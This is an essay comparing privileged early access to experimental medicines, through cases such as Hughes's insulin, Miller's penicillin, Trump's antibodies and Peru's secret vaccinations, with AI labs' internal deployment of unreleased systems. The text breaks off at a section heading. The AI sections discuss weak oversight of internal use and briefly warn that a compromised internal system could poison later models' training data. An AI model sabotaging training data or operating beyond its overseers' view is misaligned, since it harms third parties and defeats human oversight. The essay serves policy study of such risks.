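# Privileged early access to experimental medicine and its lessons for internal AI deployment

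## What is being compared?

Privileged early access is the use of a product before its general release by people who got it through position, money, connections or a job with the developer. Some patients have received investigational drugs in each of these ways, while researchers were still testing the drugs in people and before regulators had approved them for general use. Something that looks similar happens at the companies that develop the most capable AI systems (labs, for short), where staff work with systems that the public cannot use yet. Since 2025 there has been a dispute over how to monitor that work.

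Few published works directly compare privileged early access to experimental medicine with internal AI deployment. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) came close in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, which surveys how other safety-critical industries handle products still under development, including novel drugs, experimental aircraft and nuclear reactors. But they focused mostly on biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, which they judged closer to AI in how fast, widely and irreversibly harm can spread.

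### From the laboratory to approval

In the United States, a developer tests a new compound on animals first. Before giving it to anyone, the developer must file an application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) containing the animal results, manufacturing details, the plan for each study and any earlier data from people. According to *Step 3*, an FDA public guide to clinical research, the agency's reviewers then have 30 days to let the trial go ahead or impose a "clinical hold", which delays or stops it. Holds are rare, and the reasons for them include unreasonable risk to participants and too little information in the application about the dangers.

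An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the US, also reviews the research. It is an independent group that looks after the rights and welfare of the people in a study. According to FDA's *Institutional Review Boards (IRBs) and Protection of Human Subjects in Clinical Trials*, the board can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it, and it reviews the research both in advance and periodically afterwards. However, the institution itself designates the board, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, and this matters for any claim of independence. Such committees are fairly recent. They entered the World Medical Association's ethical code in the 1975 revision, according to WMA's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki*.

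Testing in people then runs through three phases. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people over several months. Most are healthy volunteers, though cancer drugs are tested in cancer patients from the start. Researchers raise the dose and track how the body processes the drug and which side effects appear. By the end, they know roughly how much of the drug a person can tolerate in the short run, but very little about its benefits.

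Phase 2 studies enroll up to several hundred patients with the disease and last from a few months to two years. eCFR's *Phases of an investigation* legally defines them as studies that evaluate whether the drug works for a particular condition and identify its common short-term side effects. But according to the FDA guide, they are too small to show whether the drug will be beneficial.

Phase 3 does that job, with 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. It usually takes the form of a randomised trial, which assigns people by chance to the drug or to a comparison, so that researchers can attribute a difference in outcomes to the drug. Without a comparison, a patient who would have recovered anyway looks like a success. Phase 3 also supplies most of the safety data, because larger trials are more likely to reveal uncommon harms. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000.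 The chance of seeing at least one case is about 8% if 80 people take the drug, 26% if 300 do, and 95% if 3,000 do. Someone who takes a drug after a Phase 1 trial found no safety problems therefore has little assurance about uncommon harms, even if the developer reported the results honestly.

Approval requires "substantial evidence" that the drug works and a separate judgement that it is safe. The FDA assumes that every drug has adverse effects, so it judges safety by whether the benefits outweigh the risks under the conditions on the label (*Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, draft guidance, 2026). The agency's public guide still mentions two large controlled trials, but in February 2026 two of its top officials announced that one good trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single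 pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that former senior officials had concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy. Researchers continue to study the drug after approval, in what the FDA calls Phase 4, because several thousand more patients can reveal effects that did not appear in earlier trials.

Most drugs never get that far. According to the FDA guide, about 70% of drugs pass Phase 1, 33% pass Phase 2 and 25 to 30% pass Phase 3. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of 6 or 7%. Norstella, which sells this kind of data, puts the figure at 6.7% for 2014 to 2023 in *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, although its rates for the separate phases differ a good deal from the FDA's. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, pooled studies going back to 1963 and found failure rates between roughly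 80 and 91%. Several of them belong to organisations that oppose animal testing and so have an interest in showing that the present system fails, but the failure rates they found are lower than the 93.3% implied by Norstella's figure. By any of these estimates, a person who takes a drug at the start of human testing is probably taking one that will never reach the market.

The odds look different if one counts patients instead of drugs and starts at Phase 2. Healio's *1 in 6 patients in phase 2 cancer trials receive therapies* (2025) reported that one in six participants in Phase 2 cancer trials received a therapy that the FDA later approved. Jonathan Kimmelman, a professor of biomedical ethics at McGill University, told Healio that the scientific value of a Phase 1 trial justifies the risk to patients, and that the prospect of getting a useful drug does not. If he is right, taking an untested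 drug privately is harder to justify, because the person runs a similar risk and nobody learns from the outcome unless somebody records it.

### Treatment outside a trial

Expanded access, or compassionate use, is a legal way to use an investigational drug as treatment outside a trial, generally for seriously ill patients who have no satisfactory alternative and cannot join one. It aims to help the patient, whereas a trial aims to find something out. FDA's *Expanded Access* warns that the agency has not found these products safe and effective, and that they may not work and may cause unexpected serious side effects. *Ethics framework for treatment use of investigational drugs* (Borysowski and Górski, 2020) says that firm conclusions about safety and efficacy come only after large Phase 3 trials, and that anything earlier is preliminary.

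*The changing landscape of expanded access to investigational drugs* (Bunnik, Aarts and van de Vathorst, 2017) describes a process in which three parties have to agree. The patient's doctor makes the request, the drug regulator evaluates it, and the company supplies the drug, usually free of charge. Some countries also require approval from an ethics committee. The company's consent is the hardest to get. Bunnik and colleagues found that companies were generally reluctant to supply drugs outside trials and were not open about when they would agree, though a new US law had begun to require them to publish their policies. Supplies are also small, because companies make early batches mainly for trials. Borysowski and Górski worry that wealthy or well-connected patients may find it easier to get a share, to the detriment of others.

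Expanded access and privileged early access overlap but are not the same. A patient with no connections whose doctor files the right forms gets expanded access without any privilege. A company scientist who takes the firm's new compound before regulators know about it has privileged early access outside any expanded access program.

### From training to release

An AI lab first trains a model on very large amounts of data. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but is not yet a finished assistant. Further training makes it follow instructions. At this point the lab may have what researchers call a helpful-only model, which complies with every request, including harmful ones. For the public version, the lab trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and typically adds filters and terms of use. The lab often releases this version in stages, first to a limited group of outside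 users and then to everyone else.

Internal deployment can begin at any point along this path, including before the safeguards exist, and it can last a long time. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release, and that Meta used TestGen-LLM, a tool for generating software tests, only inside the company. Some labs now treat the start of wide internal use as a separate decision. According to an Anthropic document cited in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), the lab set aside 24 hours to stress-test its Claude Mythos Preview model before staff at large could use it. Anthropic chose that window itself, whereas a drug developer has to wait for the FDA before entering Phase 1.

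Staff might use a version with fewer safeguards partly because research requires it, since the only way to study what a model does without its refusals is to run it without them. Safeguards also tend to make a model less capable, so people who want the most useful tool have a reason to leave some off. Labs also have less commercial pressure to keep safeguards on internally, because embarrassing answers to customers lose them business, while a bad answer to an employee may never be known outside the lab.

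Internal systems get wider permissions for a similar reason. A system that helps build the next model needs to see the lab's own code, which a customer's chatbot does not, and it may also need computing power, internal databases and the results of earlier experiments. Stix and colleagues sort the permissions into reading things, writing new things and executing actions, such as adding code to the company's shared code base without waiting for a human reviewer. Each permission makes the system more useful and its mistakes harder to contain. Stix and colleagues acknowledged in April 2025 that much of this was speculative, because outsiders knew so little about what labs did internally.

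They also distinguished three groups who might have what they call privileged access:

- The whole company, possibly including contractors. Many people with very different expertise then use the system.
- Selected teams or projects, which the lab might choose by expertise, seniority or security clearance. Fewer people can misuse the system, but fewer can see what colleagues use it for.
- A few individuals, such as the company's leaders, or in the extreme case the chief executive alone. Stix and colleagues expect little or no meaningful oversight here, assuming strong confidentiality agreements.

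AI systems may themselves be users, when one system calls on another to do part of a job. Medicine has no counterpart to that.

### Two definitions of internal deployment

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". Charnock and colleagues reject the word "exclusively". They count a model as internally deployed if a lab uses it for privileged tasks, whether or not outsiders can also use it. Privileged tasks are those that materially shape the lab's own research, development or infrastructure, including AI research, machine-learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core systems.

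Neither paper works through cases side by side, but the wording of the definitions settles the simple ones:

| What the lab does | Exclusive-use definition | Privileged-task definition |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased system writes training code | Counts | Counts |
| A publicly available system writes training code | Does not count | Counts |
| An unreleased system only drafts press releases | Counts | Does not count |
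| A publicly available system drafts press releases | Does not count | Does not count |

The disagreement has consequences in the second row. A lab might give a system permission to alter the code that trains its successor, then release that system to the public. The system would still have the same permissions inside the lab and could do the same damage, but under the exclusive-use definition, internal deployment would have ended at release. A regulator who used that definition to collect incident reports (notices that a product caused or nearly caused harm) would miss anything that went wrong inside the lab after release, and the lab could shrink its reported total by releasing sooner.

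The gap is a little narrower than the table suggests. Stix and colleagues use "AI system" to include not just the trained model but also such things as its prompts and the databases it draws on. One could argue that a public model with internal tools and no refusals is a separate system, which only the developer has. Their definition of internal deployment is also less strict than it sounds, since their examples of selected groups include government partners and outside testers.

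Charnock and colleagues would still keep a separate term, "unreleased models", for systems that only or almost only the developer can use, because outsiders can hardly assess what the most advanced ones can do or how much damage a thief could do with one. The separation is worth keeping because exclusivity determines whether staff have an advantage that others lack, but hardly matters to whether a lab supervises a powerful system properly, which depends on the system's tasks and permissions. In what follows, internal deployment therefore means a lab's use of an AI system for its own work, whether or not outsiders can use it, which is broader than either definition. An unreleased system is one that works and is in use but is not available to the general public.

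### The shared structure

The parallel between the two fields is an inference from their separate literatures. In both, a small group uses a product before outsiders can judge it, and the developer controls who gets the product and most of what anyone can learn about it. A drug company decides whether to supply a patient and runs the trials that would show whether accepting is wise. An AI lab decides which employees may use a new system and holds the test results and the records of what the system did.

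Drug developers have less complete control than AI labs do. They have to report serious side effects to the FDA during a trial, and the ethics committee can refuse the study altogether. By contrast, Charnock and colleagues describe external oversight of internal AI deployment as limited. California now requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but does not specify what the summaries must contain about the deployments themselves, so a reader can check little beyond what the lab chose to include. Charnock and colleagues think that labs have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written claim can later be used against the company that made it, but this deters a lab only if somebody is likely to discover that the claim was misleading.

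This structure raises the questions of how to monitor early use and who bears the risk. Monitoring here means recording what a product does, reviewing the record and acting on what turns up. A patient who takes an investigational drug usually bears most of the risk and, if the doctor has done the job properly, has agreed to it. Charnock and colleagues warn that a compromised system inside a lab could poison the training data of later models. Those models may harm third parties who never used the first system, did not agree to its use and may not know that it existed.

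## How have powerful and well-connected patients obtained medicines before approval?

A patient who wants an investigational drug outside a trial has to persuade the developer to provide it or find another way to get it. Patients have used personal connections, money, fame or public office to do this. In Peru, a group of officials and academics took doses that had entered the country alongside a clinical trial.

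### Connections

In January 1922, doctors in Toronto injected a pancreatic extract into Leonard Thompson, a 14-year-old with severe diabetes. The first injection failed and Thompson had an allergic reaction, but a refined version 12 days later lowered his blood sugar, according to Origins' *The First Insulin Injection as a Treatment for Diabetes*. From about early March to mid-May, the team could no longer make useful insulin, and one patient died when the supply ran out, according to University of Toronto Libraries' *Resurrections in Toronto*. When production resumed in late May, most of the tiny output went to James Havens, a young man in Rochester, New York, because his doctor had pleaded so eloquently for him.

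Elizabeth Hughes was also 14, and her father, Charles Evans Hughes, was the US Secretary of State. Thousands of diabetics in the United States and Canada needed insulin when her mother wrote to Frederick Banting, one of its discoverers, on 3 July 1922 (diaTribe's *Elizabeth's Secret* gives the date). Banting refused on 10 July, the same day that Theodore Ryder, a five-year-old who weighed 26 pounds, had his first injection in Toronto. Banting had told Ryder's uncle, a physician, to bring him in September, and the uncle had replied that the boy would not be alive by then.

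By August the American manufacturer Eli Lilly was shipping insulin to Toronto, the shortage had eased, and Banting changed his mind about Hughes. University of Toronto Libraries adds only that her family and doctor had "perhaps" pleaded again. When Banting examined her on 16 August, she weighed 45 pounds and could barely walk. Supply was still unreliable, and she wrote home that the team had gone several days without any extract.

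Hughes is therefore a weaker example of privilege than her father's job suggests. His position did not get her insulin when supply was tightest. The doctors said they were choosing the most seriously ill patients, and she was one of them. But there were far more desperate patients than doses, so severity alone could not have determined who got insulin. Havens, Ryder and Hughes each had someone who could write to Banting's team and get a reply.

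Connections mattered more clearly in the case of Anne Miller. In March 1942 she was close to death in New Haven, Connecticut, from a bloodstream infection that followed a miscarriage. Surgery, transfusions and sulfa drugs had not helped. Penicillin might help, but only a few preliminary reports on it had appeared, in England, and the US government strictly controlled the small American supply during the war. Miller's doctor, John Bumstead, was also treating the Yale physiologist John Fulton in the same hospital. Fulton was a friend of Howard Florey, who led the British work on penicillin.

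Tager (1976), who had run the laboratory tests on both the drug and Fulton's infection, described what happened next in *John F. Fulton, Coccidioidomycosis, and Penicillin*. Fulton wired a colleague of Florey's who was working at Merck, the manufacturer. Merck's medical director felt he had no authority to release any penicillin and sent Fulton to A. N. Richards, who chaired the government's Committee on Medical Research. Fulton tracked Richards down by telephone from his hospital bed. Richards would not authorise the release either and referred him to Perrin Long, the chairman of a National Research Council committee on chemotherapy, who agreed. The drug reached New Haven on 14 March, within two days of the appeal. According to Bunk, a history site, it was half of all the penicillin in the United States.

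Bumstead also wanted the penicillin for Fulton himself, but did not tell him. Fulton had a fungal infection that looked as if it might spread and kill him, and Bumstead and Tager hoped penicillin would work on that too. Tager could only speculate about whether Fulton's prominence and possible need swayed the officials who released the drug.

The penicillin arrived as a pungent brown powder, which the doctors distrusted enough to filter before injecting. Miller's fever broke by the next day. It later came back, and a second shipment cured Miller, with enough left over to cure a 64-year-old man who also had a bloodstream infection. Miller lived to 90, according to Yale New Haven Health's *Medication superstar made its U.S. debut right here*. The drug was useless for Fulton, though he recovered anyway. Tager tested a few millilitres against Fulton's fungus and found penicillin about 1,000 times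 less effective than against a susceptible bacterium.

For several months afterwards nobody could get penicillin, despite many desperate requests. One came from a doctor in California on behalf of a dying young soldier who had the same fungus as Fulton. Long refused, soundly citing Tager's test, which had been possible only because a well-connected patient got the drug first.

Hughes and Miller are also famous because their drugs worked. Most experimental drugs fail, and historians have had less reason to write about patients who used their connections to get one that did. The two stories show how patients got early access, but they are poor evidence that it is usually worth having.

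Roy Cohn, a New York lawyer and friend of President Ronald Reagan, took AZT for AIDS at the National Institutes of Health while the drug was still experimental. Popular accounts credit the White House with getting him in, which is plausible but much less certain than the steps that led to Miller's penicillin. Cohn died in August 1986. The following month, the FDA ended a trial of AZT early because of promising findings and released the drug for doctors to prescribe to people with AIDS, according to EBSCO's *AZT Treats People with AIDS*. If friends did help Cohn, they got him into a research hospital, where scientists could at least learn something from his treatment.

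### Money and influence

In October 2008, Frederick Baron, a trial lawyer and prominent fundraiser for the Democratic Party, was dying of multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. His doctor at the Mayo Clinic wanted to try natalizumab, an antibody that Biogen Idec sold as Tysabri for multiple sclerosis and Crohn's disease, because Baron's cancer cells carried the molecule it blocks. There was very little other evidence that it might help. According to Xconomy's *Biogen Turns Down Dying Patient's Request For Tysabri*, Biogen had done some animal tests, and its first myeloma trial had treated its first patient only the month before. Baron's doctor was an investigator on that trial, but Baron was too sick to join it.

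Doctors can ordinarily prescribe an approved drug for any disease, but natalizumab was an exception. It had left the market in 2005 because of a link to PML, a rare and often fatal brain infection, and returned in 2006 under a strict program that controlled who could prescribe it and monitored patients. Baron therefore needed Biogen's consent. Bill Clinton, the cyclist Lance Armstrong and Senators Ted Kennedy and John Kerry all lobbied the company for him. Baron's son Andrew wrote in an open letter that the head of the FDA had already given special approval.

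Biogen still refused. Its spokeswoman said that a bad outcome outside a controlled trial might lead to new restrictions on the drug, which about 32,000 people were taking for the approved diseases. Endpoints News' *Powerful Dems orchestrated campaign at FDA to provide Biogen drug* quoted an email, later stolen by hackers, in which a family friend gave a different reason. The friend had heard from Baron's wife that the company feared a failure in such a sick patient would skew its trial results. The friend's account is third-hand, but it is compatible with the spokeswoman's. In both, Biogen was weighing one patient's chance against a risk to other patients.

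Andrew Baron wrote that the FDA had promised not to count anything that happened to his father against the drug, which would have removed that risk. An FDA spokesman denied that the agency had made such a promise and said it considers all available information. If the spokesman was right, Biogen had reason to worry.

Baron got the drug even though Biogen never agreed. Xconomy's *Dying Cancer Patient Gets Tysabri After Biogen Idec's Earlier Denial* reported that the FDA and the Mayo Clinic had found a legal basis for giving it to him in an emergency. Biogen's spokeswoman could not say exactly how he was getting it or who would be liable if something went wrong. Baron died at the end of the month. Pink Sheet asked in *FDA's Compassionate Use Policy* whether the agency had adopted a new policy or made a special case.

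Families with fewer connections were also trying to get experimental drugs. Bexis (2008), a legal blogger, compared Baron with Jacob Gunvalson, a boy with muscular dystrophy whose family had sued PTC Therapeutics for an experimental drug. A trial judge ordered the company to supply it, but an appeals court overturned the order in December 2008.

Sid Sijbrandij was the largest investor in the company whose drug he wanted, so he did not need to lobby it. He co-founded the software company GitLab and is a billionaire, according to Century of Bio's *Going Founder Mode On Cancer*. In November 2022 doctors found an osteosarcoma, a six-centimetre tumour growing out of one of his vertebrae. Years earlier he had befriended Jose Mejía Oneto, the head of Shasqi, a start-up working on chemotherapy that becomes active only at the tumour, and had funded the company when biotech investors were sceptical.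 Shasqi's trial had already closed. In *From "default dead" to living the future of cancer care*, Sijbrandij says that everyone told them the FDA would be too slow, but that it quickly approved their application to treat a single patient.

The regulator treated this as ordinary expanded access. The privilege was in getting the company's consent. Sijbrandij writes that he had spent years keeping Mejía Oneto's company alive and that Mejía Oneto was now helping to keep him alive. This describes the conflict of interest well, although he does not present it as one.

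Sijbrandij's cancer returned after about a year in remission, and his oncologist had nothing left to recommend. He quit his job, formed his own panels of doctors and scientists, and hired someone to run his care. Sequencing showed that his tumour made unusually large amounts of a protein called FAP. He travelled to Germany for an experimental treatment that carries radiation to cells with that protein. The tumour shrank by 20%, and surgeons could then remove most of what remained. A team in Houston also made him a personalised vaccine, which took six months from first discussion to injection. By the time he published his account in 2026, he had shown no evidence of disease for more than a year.

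Sijbrandij took several of these treatments at once, so he acknowledges that nobody can be sure which of them worked. He has published more than 30 terabytes of data from his case, far more than medicine normally gets from a patient outside a trial, but a single patient has no comparison group. He also says that his care was very expensive and that he does not present it as a model.

It isn't clear that anyone else missed a dose because of him. The Houston team designed the vaccine for his tumour, so it was useless to anyone else, and he paid for work that no company would have funded. The Shasqi drug is a harder case, because other people with similar cancers might have wanted it after the trial closed but could not have phoned the chief executive to ask for it.

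### Public office

Donald Trump tested positive for COVID-19 on Thursday, 1 October 2020. The next day, doctors at the White House gave him an infusion of two laboratory-made antibodies from Regeneron. The mixture had entered late-stage trials in July. Earlier in the week of his infusion, the company had announced in a news release the results from its first 275 patients, out of a planned 1,300. Barber (2020), in *Why was the leader of the free world given an experimental therapy?*, reports that symptoms improved in six to eight days among patients who had not yet made their own antibodies, compared with 13 days in the control group. In October 2020, nobody outside the company had reviewed these figures. Later trials confirmed that the antibodies help some patients.

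Trump's doctors asked Regeneron for its antibody drug, the company agreed, and the FDA gave permission under its expanded access program. Trump had championed a "right to try" law that lets some patients get unapproved drugs without the FDA's permission, but Fortune reported that he did not use it. Leonard Schleifer, Regeneron's chief executive, said a request from the president naturally got the company's attention. Roll Call reported in *Trump's antibody drug out of reach for all but 'rare' cases* that Schleifer also belonged to Trump's private golf club in Westchester County.

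Trump received the antibodies within about a day, when fewer than ten people had received them outside a trial. *Trump is 1 of 10 people to get antibody drug* (Lanese), citing STAT News, reports that an ordinary application could take a week or more, and that the drug then took another day or two to arrive. Josh Barocas, an infectious disease doctor in Boston, said that by then a patient might have missed the period in which the drug could help.

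Regeneron's published criteria, which were standard for expanded access, required a serious illness, no alternative and no chance of joining a trial. Roll Call judged that Trump did not appear to meet them. His doctors described his symptoms as mild, although he needed extra oxygen twice. An Associated Press report in the Sentinel Colorado suggested that he could technically meet the third condition because Walter Reed, the military hospital that admitted him, was not a trial site. Regeneron would not explain how it had chosen the other recipients, citing their privacy.

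Later that month Chris Christie, a former governor of New Jersey who had helped Trump prepare for a debate, said that he had been in hospital with COVID-19 too. He had received a similar antibody there from Eli Lilly, which the FDA had also not yet authorised. Christie spent a week in intensive care, so he had a better medical claim than Trump. But he held no public office, and he thanked the company for the access.

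George Annas, who headed Boston University's centre for health law and ethics, told the Associated Press that Trump "deserves special treatment by virtue of his office". Arthur Caplan, a medical ethicist at New York University, later took a similar view of vaccines for presidents and prime ministers. They presumably reasoned that a president who cannot work disrupts decisions that affect millions of people, so giving the president a scarce dose protects more than one person. Hospitals vaccinate nurses first for a similar reason.

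Steven Joffe, the head of medical ethics at the University of Pennsylvania, rejected the conclusion. He thought it wrong for a president to get treatment that others could not, particularly in a country where many lack basic care, and he doubted that there had been an emergency. Alison Bateman-House, an ethicist at NYU, was more concerned about trials. Researchers ask people to accept the chance of a placebo on the understanding that nobody yet knows whether the drug is better. Schleifer said on television that treating the president like a trial participant would have been risky, because he might have received the placebo. Receiving the placebo would have been a loss only if the company thought it knew the drug worked, in which case it was asking its volunteers to accept something that it would not accept for Trump.

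Schleifer could answer that a company may suspect that a drug works before it has proof, and that suspicion is enough to act on when the patient is the president. That is partly fair, but Annas had also said that the question was whether the special treatment was good treatment. The argument for giving presidents priority because of their office is weaker for investigational drugs, because if a president's illness harms everyone, so do the side effects of the president's medicine. The public therefore has as much interest in keeping a president away from a bad drug as in supplying a good one. Barber, an emergency physician, thought that giving an unproven treatment to someone of Trump's stature was risky for this reason. The case for priority is strongest when a medicine has already done well in large trials, but by then the patient has the least need of privileged early access.

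The argument also applies only to people whose absence would disrupt a government, and only while they hold office, so it doesn't justify early access for Christie or a president's relatives. And anyone who relies on the public's interest in a president's health owes the public an honest account of it. Annas, Joffe and Bateman-House all complained that the White House's account was confusing. Regeneron also contacted the campaign of Joe Biden, Trump's opponent, to explain how to apply for its drug if Biden became infected, though the company said it had promised nothing. Bateman-House thought this came close to promoting an unapproved product, which is illegal, but it could also be seen as treating two possible presidents equally.

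### Doses from a trial

In 2020 the Chinese state-owned company Sinopharm was testing a COVID-19 vaccine in Peru in about 12,000 volunteers, half of whom received a placebo. It also sent 3,200 extra doses, which reporters came to call "courtesy doses", so the recipients did not have to persuade the company to make an exception. According to Scientific American's *Scandal over COVID Vaccine Trial at Peruvian Universities Prompts Outrage*, Peruvian officials had reportedly negotiated about 2,000 of the extra doses to protect the medical staff running the trial. An early inquiry traced the other 1,200 to the Chinese embassy.

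Peruvian President Martín Vizcarra received doses of a Chinese vaccine on 2 and 29 October 2020. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Insider Access to Chinese Vaccines* describes how the Peruvian outlet OjoPúblico obtained emails giving the times through a public records request. Each session appeared in the presidential records as a "business meeting". Between the two doses, Vizcarra held a vaccine-related meeting with Chinese diplomats. His wife and brother were also vaccinated.

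Congress removed Vizcarra from office that November over unrelated corruption allegations. The vaccinations stayed secret until February 2021, when local media reported his. Vizcarra said that he had bravely volunteered for the trial, but Cayetano Heredia University, which was in charge of the trial, denied that he had taken part. On 15 February, President Francisco Sagasti announced that 487 people had used their positions to get the vaccine early, according to CNN's *Hundreds of people were secretly vaccinated in Peru before official rollout* (2021). They included ministers in Sagasti's government, the heads of both universities running the trial, business executives and relatives. Even at three doses each, 487 people would have used fewer than half of the 3,200 doses.

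Ordinary Peruvians had no comparable access. The first official shipment, 300,000 doses, arrived on 7 February, and front-line health workers began to receive it two days later. By then COVID-19 had killed more than 40,000 people in the country. The health minister, Pilar Mazzetti, had publicly promised to be the last in her sector to get the vaccine, saying that a captain is the last to leave the ship, but she had already received it weeks earlier. The investigative outlet Salud con Lupa found that about 40 influential people had turned the offer down over ethical or safety concerns, so people could see at the time that something was wrong.

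Germán Málaga, the doctor who led the trial, attended the vaccination of Vizcarra and his wife at the presidential palace. He denied breaking any rule. The protocol, which he had written and the National Health Institute had approved, allowed the extra doses for "the research team and study-related personnel". Málaga told reporters that he had read this broadly, to include people who might infect those he wanted to protect, and that it covered his own family. Peruvian law restricted imported experimental products to research. Euzebiusz Jamrozik, an Oxford bioethicist, said it is not standard practice to vaccinate even the medical staff during a trial.

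Málaga also gave some people outside the trial a third dose, to see whether it improved their protection. When critics objected, he said that nobody had yet shown the vaccine to work when he gave the doses, so he was not taking anything from the public. This contradicts his other defence, that he was protecting doctors on the front line. A vaccine too uncertain for the public to miss was a poor way to protect doctors, and if he trusted it to protect them, he was choosing who would be safe. The extra doses would probably never have reached the general public, but giving them to officials was still wrong because those officials would help to choose the country's vaccines and were accepting a benefit from a company that wanted to sell one.

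Salud con Lupa reported that the manager of a firm hired to monitor the trial received a courtesy dose and a day later joined the government committee that recommended vaccine suppliers. OjoPúblico found that three Chinese manufacturers had sent at least 13,500 extra doses to Peru, Chile and Argentina, on top of 24,000 for trial volunteers. Ernesto Cabral, one of its reporters, said that companies normally send only 2 or 3% extra.

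The first consequences came quickly. Mazzetti and a deputy health minister resigned, as did the foreign minister, Elizabeth Astete, who had led the negotiations to buy Sinopharm's vaccine. The rector of Cayetano Heredia also resigned, but the rector of San Marcos, the other university, stayed on despite student protests. The National Health Institute barred Cayetano Heredia from running new trials, and the university suspended Málaga. According to Salud con Lupa, the scandal also forced about 11,000 volunteers, many of them nurses and doctors, to wait two more months to learn whether they had received the vaccine or the placebo.

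On 16 April 2021 Congress banned Vizcarra from public office for ten years, by 86 votes to none, and Mazzetti for eight, by 83 to none, according to the official record of Congreso de la República (2021). It banned Astete for one year. Rappler reported that all three denied using their positions to get the vaccine. Because of the ban, Vizcarra lost a seat in Congress that he had won days earlier with more votes than any other candidate, The Rio Times noted.

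Criminal proceedings moved far more slowly. Benavides Vargas (2023), then Peru's attorney general, asked Congress to let her charge Vizcarra and Mazzetti with *concusión*, in which officials abuse their posts to obtain an undue benefit. Congress still had not voted on the charge in March 2025. By then a constitutional court had upheld Vizcarra's ban, as La República reported in September 2024. Vizcarra received a 14-year prison sentence in November 2025, but for a separate case from his time as a regional governor, according to En Segundos (2025).

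Peru's National Academy of Medicine set up a commission to investigate how the secret vaccinations had happened. *Testing an experimental vaccine during a public health emergency* (Lanata, Ochoa and colleagues, 2025) reports the commission's findings, which include six breaches of ethical principles and five of regulatory procedure. The failures went beyond the secret vaccinations. The firm monitoring the trial had a conflict of interest, local regulators supervised the trial poorly, the independent board responsible for monitoring safety data gave no input, and nobody released the results. A *Letter to the editor* in reply stressed the extraordinary circumstances of the emergency. The emergency may well explain the hurried approvals, but it hardly explains why the president's vaccinations were recorded as a business meeting.

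### Discretion without a rule of priority

In all these cases, one person or a small group could grant access without having to justify the choice to the patients who went without. Refusals were not always final. Fulton kept telephoning until he reached an official who would agree, and Baron's friends got around Biogen's refusal. A patient without their standing would probably have given up after the first refusal.

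The cases differ more in how secret they were. Peru's officials hid what they had done, but Baron's family ran a public campaign, the White House announced Trump's treatment on the day he had it, and Sijbrandij put his tumour data online. In the American cases, the grounds for the decision stayed private. Regeneron would not say why the few other recipients of its drug had qualified, and the FDA's legal basis for allowing Baron's treatment was unclear even to the company that made the drug.

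Some rules did exist. The Toronto doctors tried to treat the sickest patients, Regeneron had published criteria, and Málaga could cite a sentence in an approved protocol. These rules set out who could get the drug, but not who should come first when too many people qualified, and both Regeneron and Málaga interpreted theirs generously for powerful people. Only Biogen had a firm rule, which barred giving natalizumab outside its approved uses or a trial, and the FDA helped Baron get the drug anyway.

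Bateman-House told Roll Call that a company should give an unapproved drug to everyone who asks, to nobody, or to a group clearly defined in advance. Outsiders can check whether a company has followed any of these policies, but they can't check case-by-case decisions made for undisclosed reasons. The public also rarely learns about the patients a company turns down, because refusals are private, so nobody knows how many patients asked for Regeneron's antibodies in the weeks before Trump received them.

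## What happened when developers tried their own medicines first?

Sinopharm's own executives took its vaccine months before the company sent its extra doses to Peru. Developers have often tried products on themselves, their staff and their families. This is the closest medical parallel to a lab using its own AI system, because in both cases the people who made the product are the first to use it and to judge the results.

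### Testing on oneself

Joseph Gilchrist, a doctor with diabetes, had been a classmate of Frederick Banting. In December 1921, three weeks before Leonard Thompson's first injection, Banting phoned him and gave him some pancreatic extract to swallow. According to Thomas Fisher Rare Book Library's *Growing the Team*, the only record is an index card noting "no beneficial result", and Banting had apparently not told the head of his laboratory about the test. Later Gilchrist tried each new batch on himself after the team had tested it on rabbits, and called himself a "human rabbit".

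These tests were useful because they addressed the narrow question of whether a particular batch worked. The team was struggling to make extract of reliable strength. Because Gilchrist had diabetes and insulin acts within hours, the team could find out whether a batch worked by testing it on him alone before giving it to a sicker patient.

Jonas Salk's test of his polio vaccine is more famous, but he learned less from it. In the spring of 1953 he injected himself, his wife and their three young sons, and called it "courage based on confidence, not daring". His colleague Julius Youngner later said that everyone in the laboratory had taken the vaccine and that he had given it to his own children. According to The Last Word on Nothing's *Polio and a Father's Certainty* (2014), Youngner thought you couldn't ask other people to take it without doing the same.

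Quillette's *It Works! It Works! It Works!* (2021) describes how Salk injected children at the Polk State School, an institution for boys and men with intellectual disabilities, a year before he vaccinated his own family in 1953. The children developed immunity to all three types of poliovirus and the vaccine appeared to be safe, which partly explains Salk's confidence in 1953. He did share the risk with his family, but only after children who were in no position to refuse had taken a larger one.

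In 2012 the physician Allen Weisse published a survey of self-experimentation in medicine over the previous two centuries. He found 465 documented episodes and eight deaths, according to Endocrine News' *Mad Scientists*. A rate of about one death per 58 episodes would be alarming in a modern trial on healthy volunteers. But many of the deaths came from experiments with infectious diseases, so the rate is a poor guide to the risk of taking an ordinary new drug.

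Weisse could count only the self-experiments that people had written down. Scientists who made a discovery had good reason to publish, and several won Nobel Prizes, while those who felt ill for a week and learned nothing had little reason to report it. Self-experiments therefore probably succeed less often than his count implies. It is harder to guess how the missing reports affect the death rate, because uneventful experiments are missing too.

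Staff at some companies routinely tried their own new drugs. In the 1940s, pharmacologists at the Danish firm Medicinalco did so under the name "Death Battalion". According to Hurley, they received a glass of port for giving a blood sample, and the year's most prolific self-experimenter won a plastic skeleton called Jacob. The practice led to an important discovery when the firm's research director felt unwell after a lunchtime beer while taking disulfiram, which doctors now use to treat alcohol dependency.

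By the second half of the 20th century, far fewer researchers were experimenting on themselves. Proto (2017) attributes this partly to Nazi medical atrocities, which drew attention to the rights of research subjects. In 2020, the practice returned on a much larger scale.

### Staff and the COVID-19 vaccines

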